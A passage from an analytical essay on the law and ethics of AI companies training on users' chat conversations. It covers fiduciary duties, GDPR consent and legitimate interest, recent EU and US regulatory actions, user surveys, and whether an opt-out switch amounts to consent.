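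The main problem for training is that a privilege restricts courts but not the company, so OpenAI could refuse to give Marta's chat to an insurer's lawyers and still train on it. Legislators could grant the privilege only to conversations that the company doesn't use for its own purposes. That would give companies a reason to offer more private chats and make the privilege much more like attorney-client privilege, which depends on the conversation staying secret.

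### Whether a company should owe loyalty

One objection to these comparisons is that a chatbot company isn't anyone's lawyer. Lawyers accept their duties when they take on a client, and they can lose their licence for breaking them. When Heppner's prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer. Lawyers also have few enough clients to discuss the risks with each one, which no company could do with hundreds of millions of users.

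Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argues that some companies should owe such duties even though they haven't volunteered for them. His paper *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) explains that the law imposes special duties on doctors and lawyers because clients depend on them, can't easily check their work, and have to reveal sensitive information to get help. Online companies invite similar trust and know far more about their users than their users know about them. Balkin would therefore treat many of them as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's, since a company could still make money from personal data as long as it didn't use the data against the people who supplied it.

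This argument seems to fit chatbots better than it fits the social networks Balkin mostly had in mind. Marta asked for advice about her health and the chatbot gave it, which is close to what a professional does.

Lina Khan and David Pozen reply in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the idea would achieve less than its supporters claim. Directors of an ordinary company already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. Doctors don't normally profit from making their patients sicker, but a company that lives on targeted advertising profits from keeping people on the site and collecting more data about them. A duty of loyalty would change little unless it were strict enough to forbid this business model. Khan and Pozen also worry that the label would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract legislators from stronger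 measures, such as limiting those companies' market power.

In 2020, Balkin answered the point about shareholders by arguing that companies have to obey the law even when it costs their shareholders money, and a duty to users would be part of the law. The conflict may also be milder at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so Marta could not.

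Khan and Pozen's criticism of the business model is harder to answer. Chatbot companies earn much of their money from subscriptions, which gives them some reason to serve users well, but they also gain from training on users' approval, and what users approve of isn't always good for them. A strict duty of loyalty might forbid a company to train a model to flatter Marta about her quarrel with Tomas, even if she gave every flattering reply a thumbs-up. It's less clear whether the duty would forbid training on a chat that teaches a model to explain ferritin. In traditional fiduciary law, an adviser usually needs a client's informed consent before using the client's secrets for its own benefit, so a court applying Balkin's idea to training might still have to decide whether a switch in a settings menu is enough to count as informed consent.

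## Does data protection law require consent at all?

Data protection law applies directly to a chatbot company, whereas a lawyer's duties apply only by analogy. If Marta lives in Milan, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers her chat about ferritin even though an American company holds it, because the company offers its service to people in the EU.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for anything it does with personal data. Consent is one of the six bases listed in Article 6, so a company can train on conversations without consent if another basis applies. Another basis probably applies to Marta's spelling questions, but her blood test is health data, which has its own, stricter rule.

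### Why a switch that is already on isn't consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must have a real choice and be able to refuse without suffering for it. She must agree to a particular purpose, knowing at least who will use her data and what for, and must show her agreement by a statement or some clear action. The company must also be able to prove that she consented, and must make it as easy to withdraw consent as to give it.

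The Court of Justice of the European Union applied these conditions to a pre-ticked box in its *Planet49* judgment of October 2019. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry page had a box, ticked by default, that allowed the company to place cookies on people's devices to track their browsing. People could untick the box and still enter. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't valid consent, because nobody could tell whether people had agreed or just hadn't read the text beside it. It also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't consent to the cookies, since consent has to relate specifically to the use in question.

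Both holdings closely fit the training settings. ChatGPT's setting is on by default, so leaving it on can't count as consent under the GDPR. Claude's 2025 pop-up showed users the choice, but a European court would probably treat its pre-set switch like the ticked box and its single "Accept" button like the lottery's button.

This doesn't make either arrangement unlawful, because the company can rely on a different legal basis, and the GDPR doesn't rank consent above the others. Companies have good reasons to avoid relying on consent. If they did, they would lose the data of everyone who ignored the question, and they would have to stop using the data of anyone who later withdrew consent. For training, companies usually rely on legitimate interest instead, as OpenAI does.

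### The three-part test, applied to a chat log

A company that relies on legitimate interest has to show that it is pursuing a legitimate interest, that it needs the data to do so, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't override its own. The main guidance on how this works for AI is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB brings together the national regulators and wrote the opinion at the Irish regulator's request. The opinion sets out what regulators should consider but doesn't determine whether any particular company meets these conditions.

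**The interest** has to be lawful, real rather than speculative, and clearly and precisely stated. The EDPB gives "developing the service of a conversational agent to assist users" as an example of an interest that can qualify, so a chatbot company should pass this part easily. "Improve the model for everyone" is a less precise statement of the same interest, and a regulator could ask for more detail.

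The company must show that training on the data serves its purpose and that no less intrusive method would work just as well. If it could reach the same goal without personal data, it doesn't need the data. Regulators should also consider whether the amount of data is proportionate.

An October 2024 ruling by the Court of Justice complicates the necessity test. The Dutch lawn tennis association had sold its members' details to sponsors, and the Court pointed out that it could have told its members beforehand and asked their permission. The EDPB refers regulators to this passage when a company holds data that people gave it directly, though it notes that the case was about disclosure to third parties. The passage is better read to mean that asking first counts as a less intrusive method only if it would achieve the purpose as effectively as not asking. If asking always counted, no company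 that could contact its users would pass the test, and legitimate interest would in effect require consent.

Companies haven't shown publicly whether a model trained only on volunteers' conversations would perform as well as one trained on everyone's. The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company, so a regulator could reasonably ask it to make that comparison.

The regulator then weighs the company's interest against the effects on users, considering how private the data is, how much of it there is and what could happen to it. Much depends on what people reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that people don't necessarily expect a use just because the privacy policy mentions it. It also suggests asking whether the data would change the service only for the user who supplied it or for all customers. Marta might expect the chatbot to remember her iron levels for her own benefit, but training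 on them would change the service for all customers.

The Court of Justice was sceptical of a similar argument in a 2023 case about Meta's practice of combining Facebook users' data with data from other websites and apps. It accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its impact on users and the fact that they couldn't reasonably expect it. A chatbot company could reply that Marta has less reason to be surprised, because she typed her message into the company's own product. But she also told the chatbot about her brother's diagnosis, which she probably wouldn't have shared with Facebook.

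If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add safeguards, such as the training switch, to tip it back. People whose data a company uses on this basis already have a right to object under Article 21, but only on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. A switch that anyone can turn off without giving a reason goes further than the law requires, so the EDPB lists an unconditional opt-out, available before the processing starts, among the safeguards that can count in a company's favour. Under European law, then, Marta's switch helps the company justify using her data without her consent, rather than recording that she consented.

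The details of the opt-out matter a lot under this approach. The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting a training set and using it, so that people can exercise their rights. OpenAI's switch is a weaker safeguard because it doesn't cover older chats. Marta could still object under Article 21 to the use of her old chat, and her brother's secret would be a good ground. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a rating overrides the opt-out.

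A company would have a fairly strong case for training on ordinary conversations if it showed users a clear notice before their first chat and applied any later refusal to old chats too. A company that relies on a setting many users have never seen has a weaker case, and no European court has yet ruled on such a setting.

### Health and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain kinds of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interest isn't one of them. The exceptions most relevant to training are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Neither covers Marta's blood test, because she hasn't published it and leaving a switch on isn't ordinary consent, let alone explicit consent.

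Opinion 28/2024 leaves sensitive data out of its analysis but reminds regulators of a strict ruling from the 2023 Meta case. Under that ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. If, hypothetically, 1 in 100 chats mentioned somebody's health, a random batch of 1,000 would have a better than 99.99% chance of including at least one such chat ($1 - 0.99^{1000}$). Taken literally, the ruling would stop a company from training on almost any large collection of raw chats without explicit consent or another exception.

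Companies can argue that they separate the data by filtering out sensitive chats before training. That would help, but the filter has to process the sensitive chats to find them, and it will miss some. Removing Marta's name but leaving her diagnosis isn't enough if someone could still identify her from the rest. Since she uploaded her report to get an answer to her question, a company could more easily argue that she explicitly agreed to that use than to training.

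For the kind of conversation that worries people most, current European law probably requires a company to either get consent or keep the conversation out of training. Regulators haven't enforced the rule that strictly against chatbot companies.

### The Italian fine that didn't survive

Italy's data protection authority came closest to a decision on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. In November 2024, it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media about AI training. The authority alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without a legal basis, had an inadequate privacy policy and had failed to report a data breach.

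On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole order. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court considered only jurisdiction, the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main establishment in the EU answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish what OpenAI had done before then. The court disagreed and held that the authority should have passed the case to Ireland.

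WSGR, the law firm that represented OpenAI, announced the result as a win in a "landmark" case. OpenAI won completely, but the court did not decide whether the training was lawful. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations.

### Ireland's quieter approach

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the most important national regulator on this issue because most of the large American AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. It has tended to press companies to change their plans rather than fine them. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after the commission asked it to. That August, the commission went to the Irish High Court over the use of public posts on X to train Grok, X's chatbot, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data. In April 2025, the commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

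The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of this supervision, with chapters on companies' legal basis for using data and on people's right to object. The supervision continues, and the Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, reports recent talks with several global technology companies about AI agents, other personalised tools and related model training.

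This approach can change a product before anyone uses it, which a fine two years later can't do. But outsiders can't easily check what a company offered or why the regulator accepted it, and private talks set no precedent that Marta could rely on.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

Meta went ahead with its plan in May 2025, after making changes that the Irish regulator recommended. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block the plan, but the court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start.

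The court held that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. It accepted that Meta needed large amounts of data and had no equally effective alternative. Meta had told users about the plan, let them object and taken steps to make people harder to identify. The court read the ban on processing sensitive data narrowly. People who post about their own health on a public profile have made that information public themselves. In the court's view, the ban protects other people named in such posts only once they ask Meta to remove the material.

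AI companies can fairly cite this as the most favourable European ruling on training. But the court examined the case only provisionally, in urgent proceedings, and the case mainly concerned public posts by adults. Much of the reasoning depends on the posts being public. Search engines could already find them, and users could protect them by making them private. Marta's chat was private from the start, so the same reasoning could even count against training on it.

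If a regulator found that a company had trained a model unlawfully, it could, according to the EDPB, fine the company, order it to delete some or all of the training data and, where proportionate, order it to delete the model. However, if the company can show that the finished model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it is insignificant, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself. The company could then be fined for the training but keep using the model.

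### Article 88c, rejected and revived

EU lawmakers may settle part of this question by amending the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, stating expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported this in February 2026 on condition that the law included safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026).

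The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, were more hostile at first. Their compromise text of 15 April explicitly opposed the article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the decision as final. By June, the reference to legitimate interest had moved out of the binding text. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the remaining reforms were mostly in guidance and in recitals, the explanatory passages that accompany EU laws. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) said that a recital wouldn't give businesses enough certainty and asked for the article to be restored.

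The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a new position on 21 October, which restored a previously dropped article as Article 88bis. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the article would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, with safeguards and the right to object under Article 21.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany did so mainly because it thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly, not to defend users' consent, and it had earlier proposed exempting some companies from the GDPR altogether. Estonia, Latvia and Bulgaria had objected to the AI clause on principle during the negotiations, because the GDPR is supposed to apply to all technologies alike.

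As of December 2026, none of this is law. The European Parliament must agree its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree strongly. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. They had more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

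The campaign group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems has won two major privacy cases at the Court of Justice, has led the opposition. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". It argues that the clause would in effect presume that an AI company's interest outweighs the user's, and that the safeguards add nothing, since Article 21 applies anyway. Schrems told The Irish Times, in *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations to use". noyb also draws the opposite conclusion to Salla, arguing that American companies would gain the most from permission to use European data because they have the most of it.

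The important disagreement is about the presumption. KIberblick, by contrast, says the balancing test would remain, because the clause refers to the article that contains it. This reading seems more natural, and if it is correct, the clause would change less than either side suggests, since the EDPB already accepts that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. But a company in court would surely argue that lawmakers had already weighed the interests, and some judges might agree. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that the company still has to pass all three parts of the test.

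For Marta's blood test, the Council's text may matter more. It adds an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training data incidentally. The company must not collect such data on purpose and must delete any it finds. If it can't delete the data, it must keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. This makes sense for a stray diagnosis in a huge collection of web pages, but it fits a chatbot badly if the company encourages people to upload test results, because health data is then a predictable part of what it collects.

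### The United States

If Marta lives in Ohio instead of Milan, the company doesn't need to pass a balancing test. US federal law mostly relies on the "notice and choice" approach that Solove criticises. A company can generally do what it discloses in its privacy policy, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices.

In February 2024, FTC staff warned in a post on the agency's website that a company may be breaking the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The post wasn't a binding rule, but the FTC had already enforced the idea behind it. In 2023, it charged the genetic testing company 1Health.io with changing its privacy policy and applying the new version to data that customers had already handed over.

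Anthropic's 2025 change mostly avoids this problem. The company announced it, showed users a pop-up and didn't train on old chats unless users resumed them. A company that had promised not to train on chats and then edited a help page would face much more legal risk. Because the rule applies to broken promises, it gives the least protection to users of a company that never promised anything.

The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models. The clearest example is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, when for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. It also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and the face recognition models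 it had developed with them. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photos of customers and any models built from them.

These orders take away what the company gained, which a fine may not do. But they came from settlements and involved models far smaller and cheaper than a leading chatbot. They were also imposed for deception or careless use, not for the lack of an opt-in. If Everalbum had described its default honestly, the FTC would have had a much weaker case.

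The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people more rights. They can ask a company what information it holds about them, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it. Since 2025, the law has made clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. But a company that trains its own model on its users' chats isn't selling them, so the right to opt out of sales doesn't apply. People can also limit how a company uses their sensitive information, but that right has an exception for improving the company's own service, which arguably covers training.

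A less familiar rule in the regulations under the Act may help Marta more. A company's purpose for using data must match what consumers reasonably expect or be compatible with the context in which it collected the data. Otherwise the company needs consent, and a confusing or lopsided choice doesn't count as consent. California could therefore require an opt-in for training if ordinary users don't expect it, and showing that would take evidence about users rather than the wording of a policy.

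Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, goes further by requiring consent before a company collects or processes consumer health data beyond what it needs to provide the service a person requested. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The company needs Marta's ferritin result to explain it to her, but it doesn't need to train a model on the result to do that. On a plain reading, an opt-out isn't enough to allow training on her chat in Seattle, though it may be enough in Ohio.

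### Brazil stops the training first

Brazil's data protection law resembles the GDPR and also allows processing on the basis of legitimate interest, but its regulator has acted faster than the European ones. In June 2024, Meta changed its privacy policy in Brazil to let it train AI on public posts. On 2 July, the regulator ordered it to stop immediately, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it didn't comply.

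One of the regulator's reasons was that Meta had probably chosen the wrong legal basis, because the posts could include sensitive data. The regulator also said that Meta hadn't explained the change clearly and had made objecting too difficult, and it was concerned about children's data.

The regulator lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form and exclude minors' accounts for the time being. People without an account could also object. So even a regulator willing to halt the training ended up with a better opt-out rather than an opt-in. It got that opt-out before the training went ahead, whereas Italy's dispute with OpenAI over ChatGPT ran for almost three years without a ruling on the main question.

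### Legal without agreement

To pass the legitimate interest test, a company must show that its reasons for training outweigh its users' interests, given the safeguards it offers. The test doesn't require users to have agreed to the training.

Training on conversations without users' agreement can still be ethically acceptable, as research on medical records can be when an ethics committee waives consent. Under the legitimate interest test, a company weighs similar things, but it is judging its own product. The EDPB suggests that regulators consider whether the company has published its balancing test, which would at least let outsiders check the reasoning. Until a regulator or court examines that reasoning, the claim that an opt-out is lawful rests mostly on the company's own opinion.

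The law can also be stricter than ethics requires. Under *Planet49*, even a user who read Claude's pop-up and deliberately left the switch on hasn't legally consented, although she did authorise the training. The court's rule protects people who never looked, and she only has to press a switch to give the same permission.

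## Do users know, and does leaving the setting on count as agreement?

Users may leave the training setting on because they want to allow training, or because, like Marta, they have never opened the settings menu. They may also keep forgetting to turn it off, or think the company will use their chats regardless. How much the company can infer from the setting depends on how many users are like Marta, and several surveys give a rough idea of that number.

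### Who knows about the setting

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. In the summer of 2024, 53.8% of them didn't know that companies could use their data to improve models, and another 10.5% believed this didn't happen. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out.

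Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, found more awareness among 211 UK adults, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. About three quarters had heard of companies training on chats, but only 61 people (28.9%) knew that they could opt out, and 15 (7.1%) had done so. If those 15 were among the 61, then 46 people knew about the setting and left it on. (The paper gives 41, but calls it three quarters of the 61, which fits 46.) The other 150 didn't know they could opt out, so about 77% of the 196 people who had left training on couldn't have meant it as agreement.

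No chatbot company appears to have published the share of its users who turn training off, so surveys are the best guide. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, studied 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support. Each participant rated four of nine privacy controls. Of those who rated the training opt-out, 14% said they had used it for such conversations. That is twice the UK figure, but low for people who discuss depression and failing relationships. Of those who rated the delete button, 46% had used it.

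Awareness may not have risen much since 2024. In DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 US adults, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, which is close to the figure Grosse and Ebert found. DuckDuckGo had a reason to want this result, since it sells access to a rival, private chatbot, and the sample included people who don't use chatbots.

People who know about the setting often misunderstand it. When Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock-up, 36% thought opting out would also remove what the model had already learned from them, and 10% thought it would do nothing. One participant complained that "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for". A participant in Kwesi and colleagues' study didn't know whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's.

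People seem more likely to use the setting when it is put in front of them. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students tasks on a simulated ChatGPT without telling them that the study was about privacy. In the first session, nobody used the controls for training or memory. In the second, a panel with shortcuts to both appeared whenever a message contained details such as names or addresses. Eight students noticed the shortcuts and five used at least one. Ten students are too few to give a reliable rate, but even these future programmers left the settings alone until the panel appeared.

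### Whether people mind

Users' ignorance of the setting would matter less if nearly all of them would be happy with training. Whether they should be happy depends partly on where the information came from. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy means information moves in ways that fit the context in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. A patient who tells a doctor about a family illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

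Nissenbaum's theory describes each flow of information by what the information is, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Marta sends facts about herself and Tomas to a chatbot on the understanding that it will answer her question. If the company trains on the chat, the sender and the facts stay the same, but a contractor may also receive the facts, and the company is using them to build a product. Under Nissenbaum's theory, that change is a reason for concern but doesn't prove the new flow is wrong, since some new flows are improvements and a society can decide to accept them.

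The theory is harder to apply to chatbots than to doctors because chatbots are too new to have settled norms. Marta might compare her chatbot to a nurse, a search engine or a diary, and each comparison suggests different rules.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Of these, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above emails and social media posts but below texts and phone calls. Even so, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their finances.

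Each person then judged 30 invented scenarios in which a user's ChatGPT conversations had been shared. The software varied seven details at random: who received the conversations, in which country, for what purpose, which conversations they were, whether the user knew or had been asked, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether personal details had been removed. For example, a big technology company might get a user's health conversations to train future models, without telling the user. A hospital might get all of a user's conversations to assess mental health, after asking for consent.

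People rated how appropriate each use was on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 37.6. The researchers then estimated how much each detail changed the rating.

| Change to the scenario | Effect on appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 points |
| Informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Not anonymised | −1.4 points |
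| Personal details left in | −2.0 points |

The recipient, purpose, country and type of conversation had no detectable effect. People disliked sharing with a charity about as much as sharing with an insurer.

These results give only modest support to the idea that consent makes training acceptable. A scenario with all three protections, in which a hospital used the chats to improve people's experience of AI, still scored only about 41. The survey also showed no clear advantage to asking for consent over merely informing people. But the scenarios specified only that someone had asked the user, not that the user had agreed, so they didn't really test consent. Most people may also have been unwilling to read 30 similar paragraphs closely enough to follow seven changing details.

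The same survey asked some simpler questions, and the answers fit Nissenbaum's theory better, because the purpose did seem to matter. On average, people were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to give them more personal answers (63 out of 100), but not to let anyone use it to make their social media posts more popular (27).

Surveys that ask directly about training give conflicting results. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% were uncomfortable with it. In Malki and colleagues' UK survey, 73.9% were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all, which made training the least worrying of ten practices and risks. The two surveys differed in country, sample and wording. The UK participants were much more worried about leaks and about someone extracting other users' data from a chatbot, and Malki and colleagues suspect that many didn't realise training could lead to such extraction.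 Nobody can say with confidence how many users object, and the number probably depends on how much they have been told.

### What a default does

Even people who object often leave a setting alone. The most famous evidence comes from organ donation. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) compared European countries where people have to sign up as donors with countries that count everyone as a donor unless they object. In Germany, which required people to sign up, 12% had consented, compared with 99.98% in neighbouring Austria, which presumed consent. It's hard to believe that the two countries' views differed that much.

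They also ran an online experiment with 161 people. 42% chose to be donors when the default was not to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. Among those who had to choose with no default, 79% chose to donate. So in this case, the result under the opt-out default was close to what people chose when they had to decide.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. By the usual conversion, an effect of that size would raise uptake from 30% to about 60%. The results varied a lot between studies, and a few defaults had no effect or backfired. Defaults tended to have a stronger effect when people took them as a recommendation, which is a concern if users trust the company that sets them.

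A test closer to chatbots came in April 2021, when Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Previously, people who didn't want to be tracked had to find a setting. The analytics company Flurry estimated that about 4% of US users and 12% of users worldwide allowed tracking in the first weeks. AppsFlyer, another analytics company, counted only people who had seen a prompt and found that roughly 40% allowed it. Both estimates are far below the share of users who could be tracked when tracking was allowed by default. But Apple's prompt used the unflattering word "track", and people might be more willing to share data with a chatbot they like than with an advertiser.

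An invented example shows what this means for the training switch. Suppose 60% of users object to training, but only 15% of those who object ever turn it off. Of 100 users, 60 object and 9 of them opt out, which leaves 51 objectors among the 91 people whose setting is still on:

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.85}{1 - 0.60 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.51}{0.91} \approx 56\%$$

Most of the people the company treats as having agreed would then object. But the company sees only that 9% have opted out, which is close to the 7.1% in Malki and colleagues' survey. It would see the same 9% if only 9 users in 100 objected and all of them found the switch and turned it off. The company therefore can't tell from a low opt-out rate alone whether most of the users who left the setting on object or none do.

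### When silence counts as consent

Silence can be real consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the political philosopher A. John Simmons examines John Locke's claim that people consent to a government by living under it. He gives the example of a company chairman who tells the board that he is moving the next meeting, asks for objections and waits. If nobody speaks, the members have consented. Simmons sets out five conditions that silence must meet to count as consent, and the training settings meet some of them.

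1. *The person knows that the situation calls for consent.* ChatGPT's setting fails for most users, since they don't know that it exists. Claude's 2025 pop-up passes for anyone who read it, but not for someone who thought "Accept" referred only to the terms.
2. *There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.* ChatGPT users can object whenever they like, which sounds more generous than a chairman's pause. But the chairman has asked a question, so the silence that follows is an answer. A switch in a menu asks nothing. Claude's users had a question in front of them and several weeks to answer it.
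3. *The person can tell when it is too late to object.* ChatGPT's setting fails. Because opting out doesn't cover older chats, Marta needed to object before she uploaded her blood test, and she had no way of knowing that. Claude's pop-up came with a deadline for choosing, though users can't see when a training run takes up a particular chat.
4. *Objecting is reasonably easy.* Simmons imagines a chairman who asks objectors to signal by cutting off an arm. Both companies pass easily, at least for people who know where the switch is. Others do worse. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which examines social media comments about harm from AI, quotes someone whose platform wanted screenshots proving that its AI held their personal information before it would let them opt out.
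5. *Objecting doesn't cost the person too much.* Both pass, because users can refuse and keep the chatbot. This was less clear in 2023, when people who opted out through ChatGPT's settings lost their chat history. They could avoid this with a separate form, but *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) found the link to it buried in a help article. All but five of the 19 users interviewed for that study were unaware of the privacy controls.

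ChatGPT therefore does well on the conditions for a free choice but badly on the conditions for silence to count as consent. Simmons thinks tacit consent must be intentional, as Faden and Beauchamp's autonomous authorisation must be, so on his view Marta hasn't consented at all by leaving the switch on.

The 46 people in Malki and colleagues' survey who knew about the switch and left it on give OpenAI a better case. Some of them probably did agree, but others may have given up on privacy controls. In Kwesi and colleagues' study, 59 of the 354 participants (16.7%) thought that no privacy control would really protect them. One of them said that deleting a Facebook account doesn't make Facebook delete its copy of the data. A person who leaves the switch on because she thinks turning it off would do nothing hasn't agreed to training, even if she knows about the switch and could turn it off in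 seconds.

### The case for opt-out

Someone could accept all this and still defend opt-out as the better arrangement. People who care can refuse without losing anything, and the rest don't have to spend time on the question. If a company asked 500 million users a ten-second question, answering it would take them about 1.4 million hours in total. Many users may not mind, as the UK survey suggests, and later users probably get a better model.

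Opt-in also gets some people's wishes wrong. In the invented example, 40 users in 100 don't mind training. If only 15% of them turned it on, the company would leave out 34 people who don't mind, while opt-out would include 51 people who object. If only 20 users in 100 objected, opt-out would wrongly include 17 people and opt-in would wrongly leave out 68. If the aim is to match as many people's wishes as possible, opt-out is better whenever objectors are a minority and both groups are equally unlikely to change the setting.

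This is a good argument, but it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The company loses a little data if it leaves out a willing user, but if it includes Marta against her wishes, it uses her brother's secret without permission and can't take the chat back out of the finished model. This is why wrongly assuming consent is normally treated as the worse mistake. For example, a surgeon who wrongly assumes that a patient would refuse makes a much smaller mistake than one who wrongly assumes that she would agree.

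The argument also depends on what share of users would agree if neither option were preselected, which companies could measure but haven't published. Johnson and Goldstein could defend an opt-out default for organ donation because they had asked a group of people to choose without a default. A chatbot company could do the same by asking a random sample of users a plain question with neither answer selected. If 79% said yes, the case for opt-out would be much stronger. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up came close, but its switch was already on, so even a published result would have been hard to interpret.

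### Why opt-in doesn't escape the problem

If OpenAI asked Marta before her first chat, she would at least know that she had a choice, but her "yes" might not mean much. Solove's *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) argues that people can't manage their privacy one decision at a time, even if every company behaves well, because too many companies collect data for anyone to study them all. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an average American would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. People respond by not reading them, and *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) found that the 267 US chatbot users in its survey seldom read privacy policies.

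People who face too many consent requests tend to press whichever button dismisses them, and companies can design the buttons. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) tested cookie banners, which are supposed to be opt-in, and found that moving the refusal button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. An opt-in rule for training could produce the same sort of agreement unless it also governed how companies ask.

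Solove also argues that harm often comes from combining facts that look harmless separately. Marta might reasonably agree to training on her question about ferritin, on a chat about a family dinner and on a request for directions to a clinic. Together, the three chats could identify her family and reveal what Tomas is hiding. She can't weigh that risk when she agrees to training on the first, because she hasn't written the others yet.

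The dilemma is that the obvious alternative takes the decision away from Marta. A legal ban on training on health conversations would protect her, but it would also stop a patient with a rare disease from sharing chats so that future models know more about it. Solove later proposed keeping consent but giving it less power, in an attempt to avoid both outcomes. Opt-in alone solves neither of the problems he describes. If the company asks once, at sign-up, Marta has to decide before she knows whether she will ever upload a blood test. If it asks before every sensitive chat, she will soon stop reading the question.

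## Can one user's consent cover children, people mentioned in chats and other users?

If a user named Marta reads a clear question about training and says yes, she consents only for herself. Her chat also contains her brother's diagnosis, and the model trained on it will be used by people who were never asked about the training. The company's other users include children, and adults who are unable to decide.

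### Children

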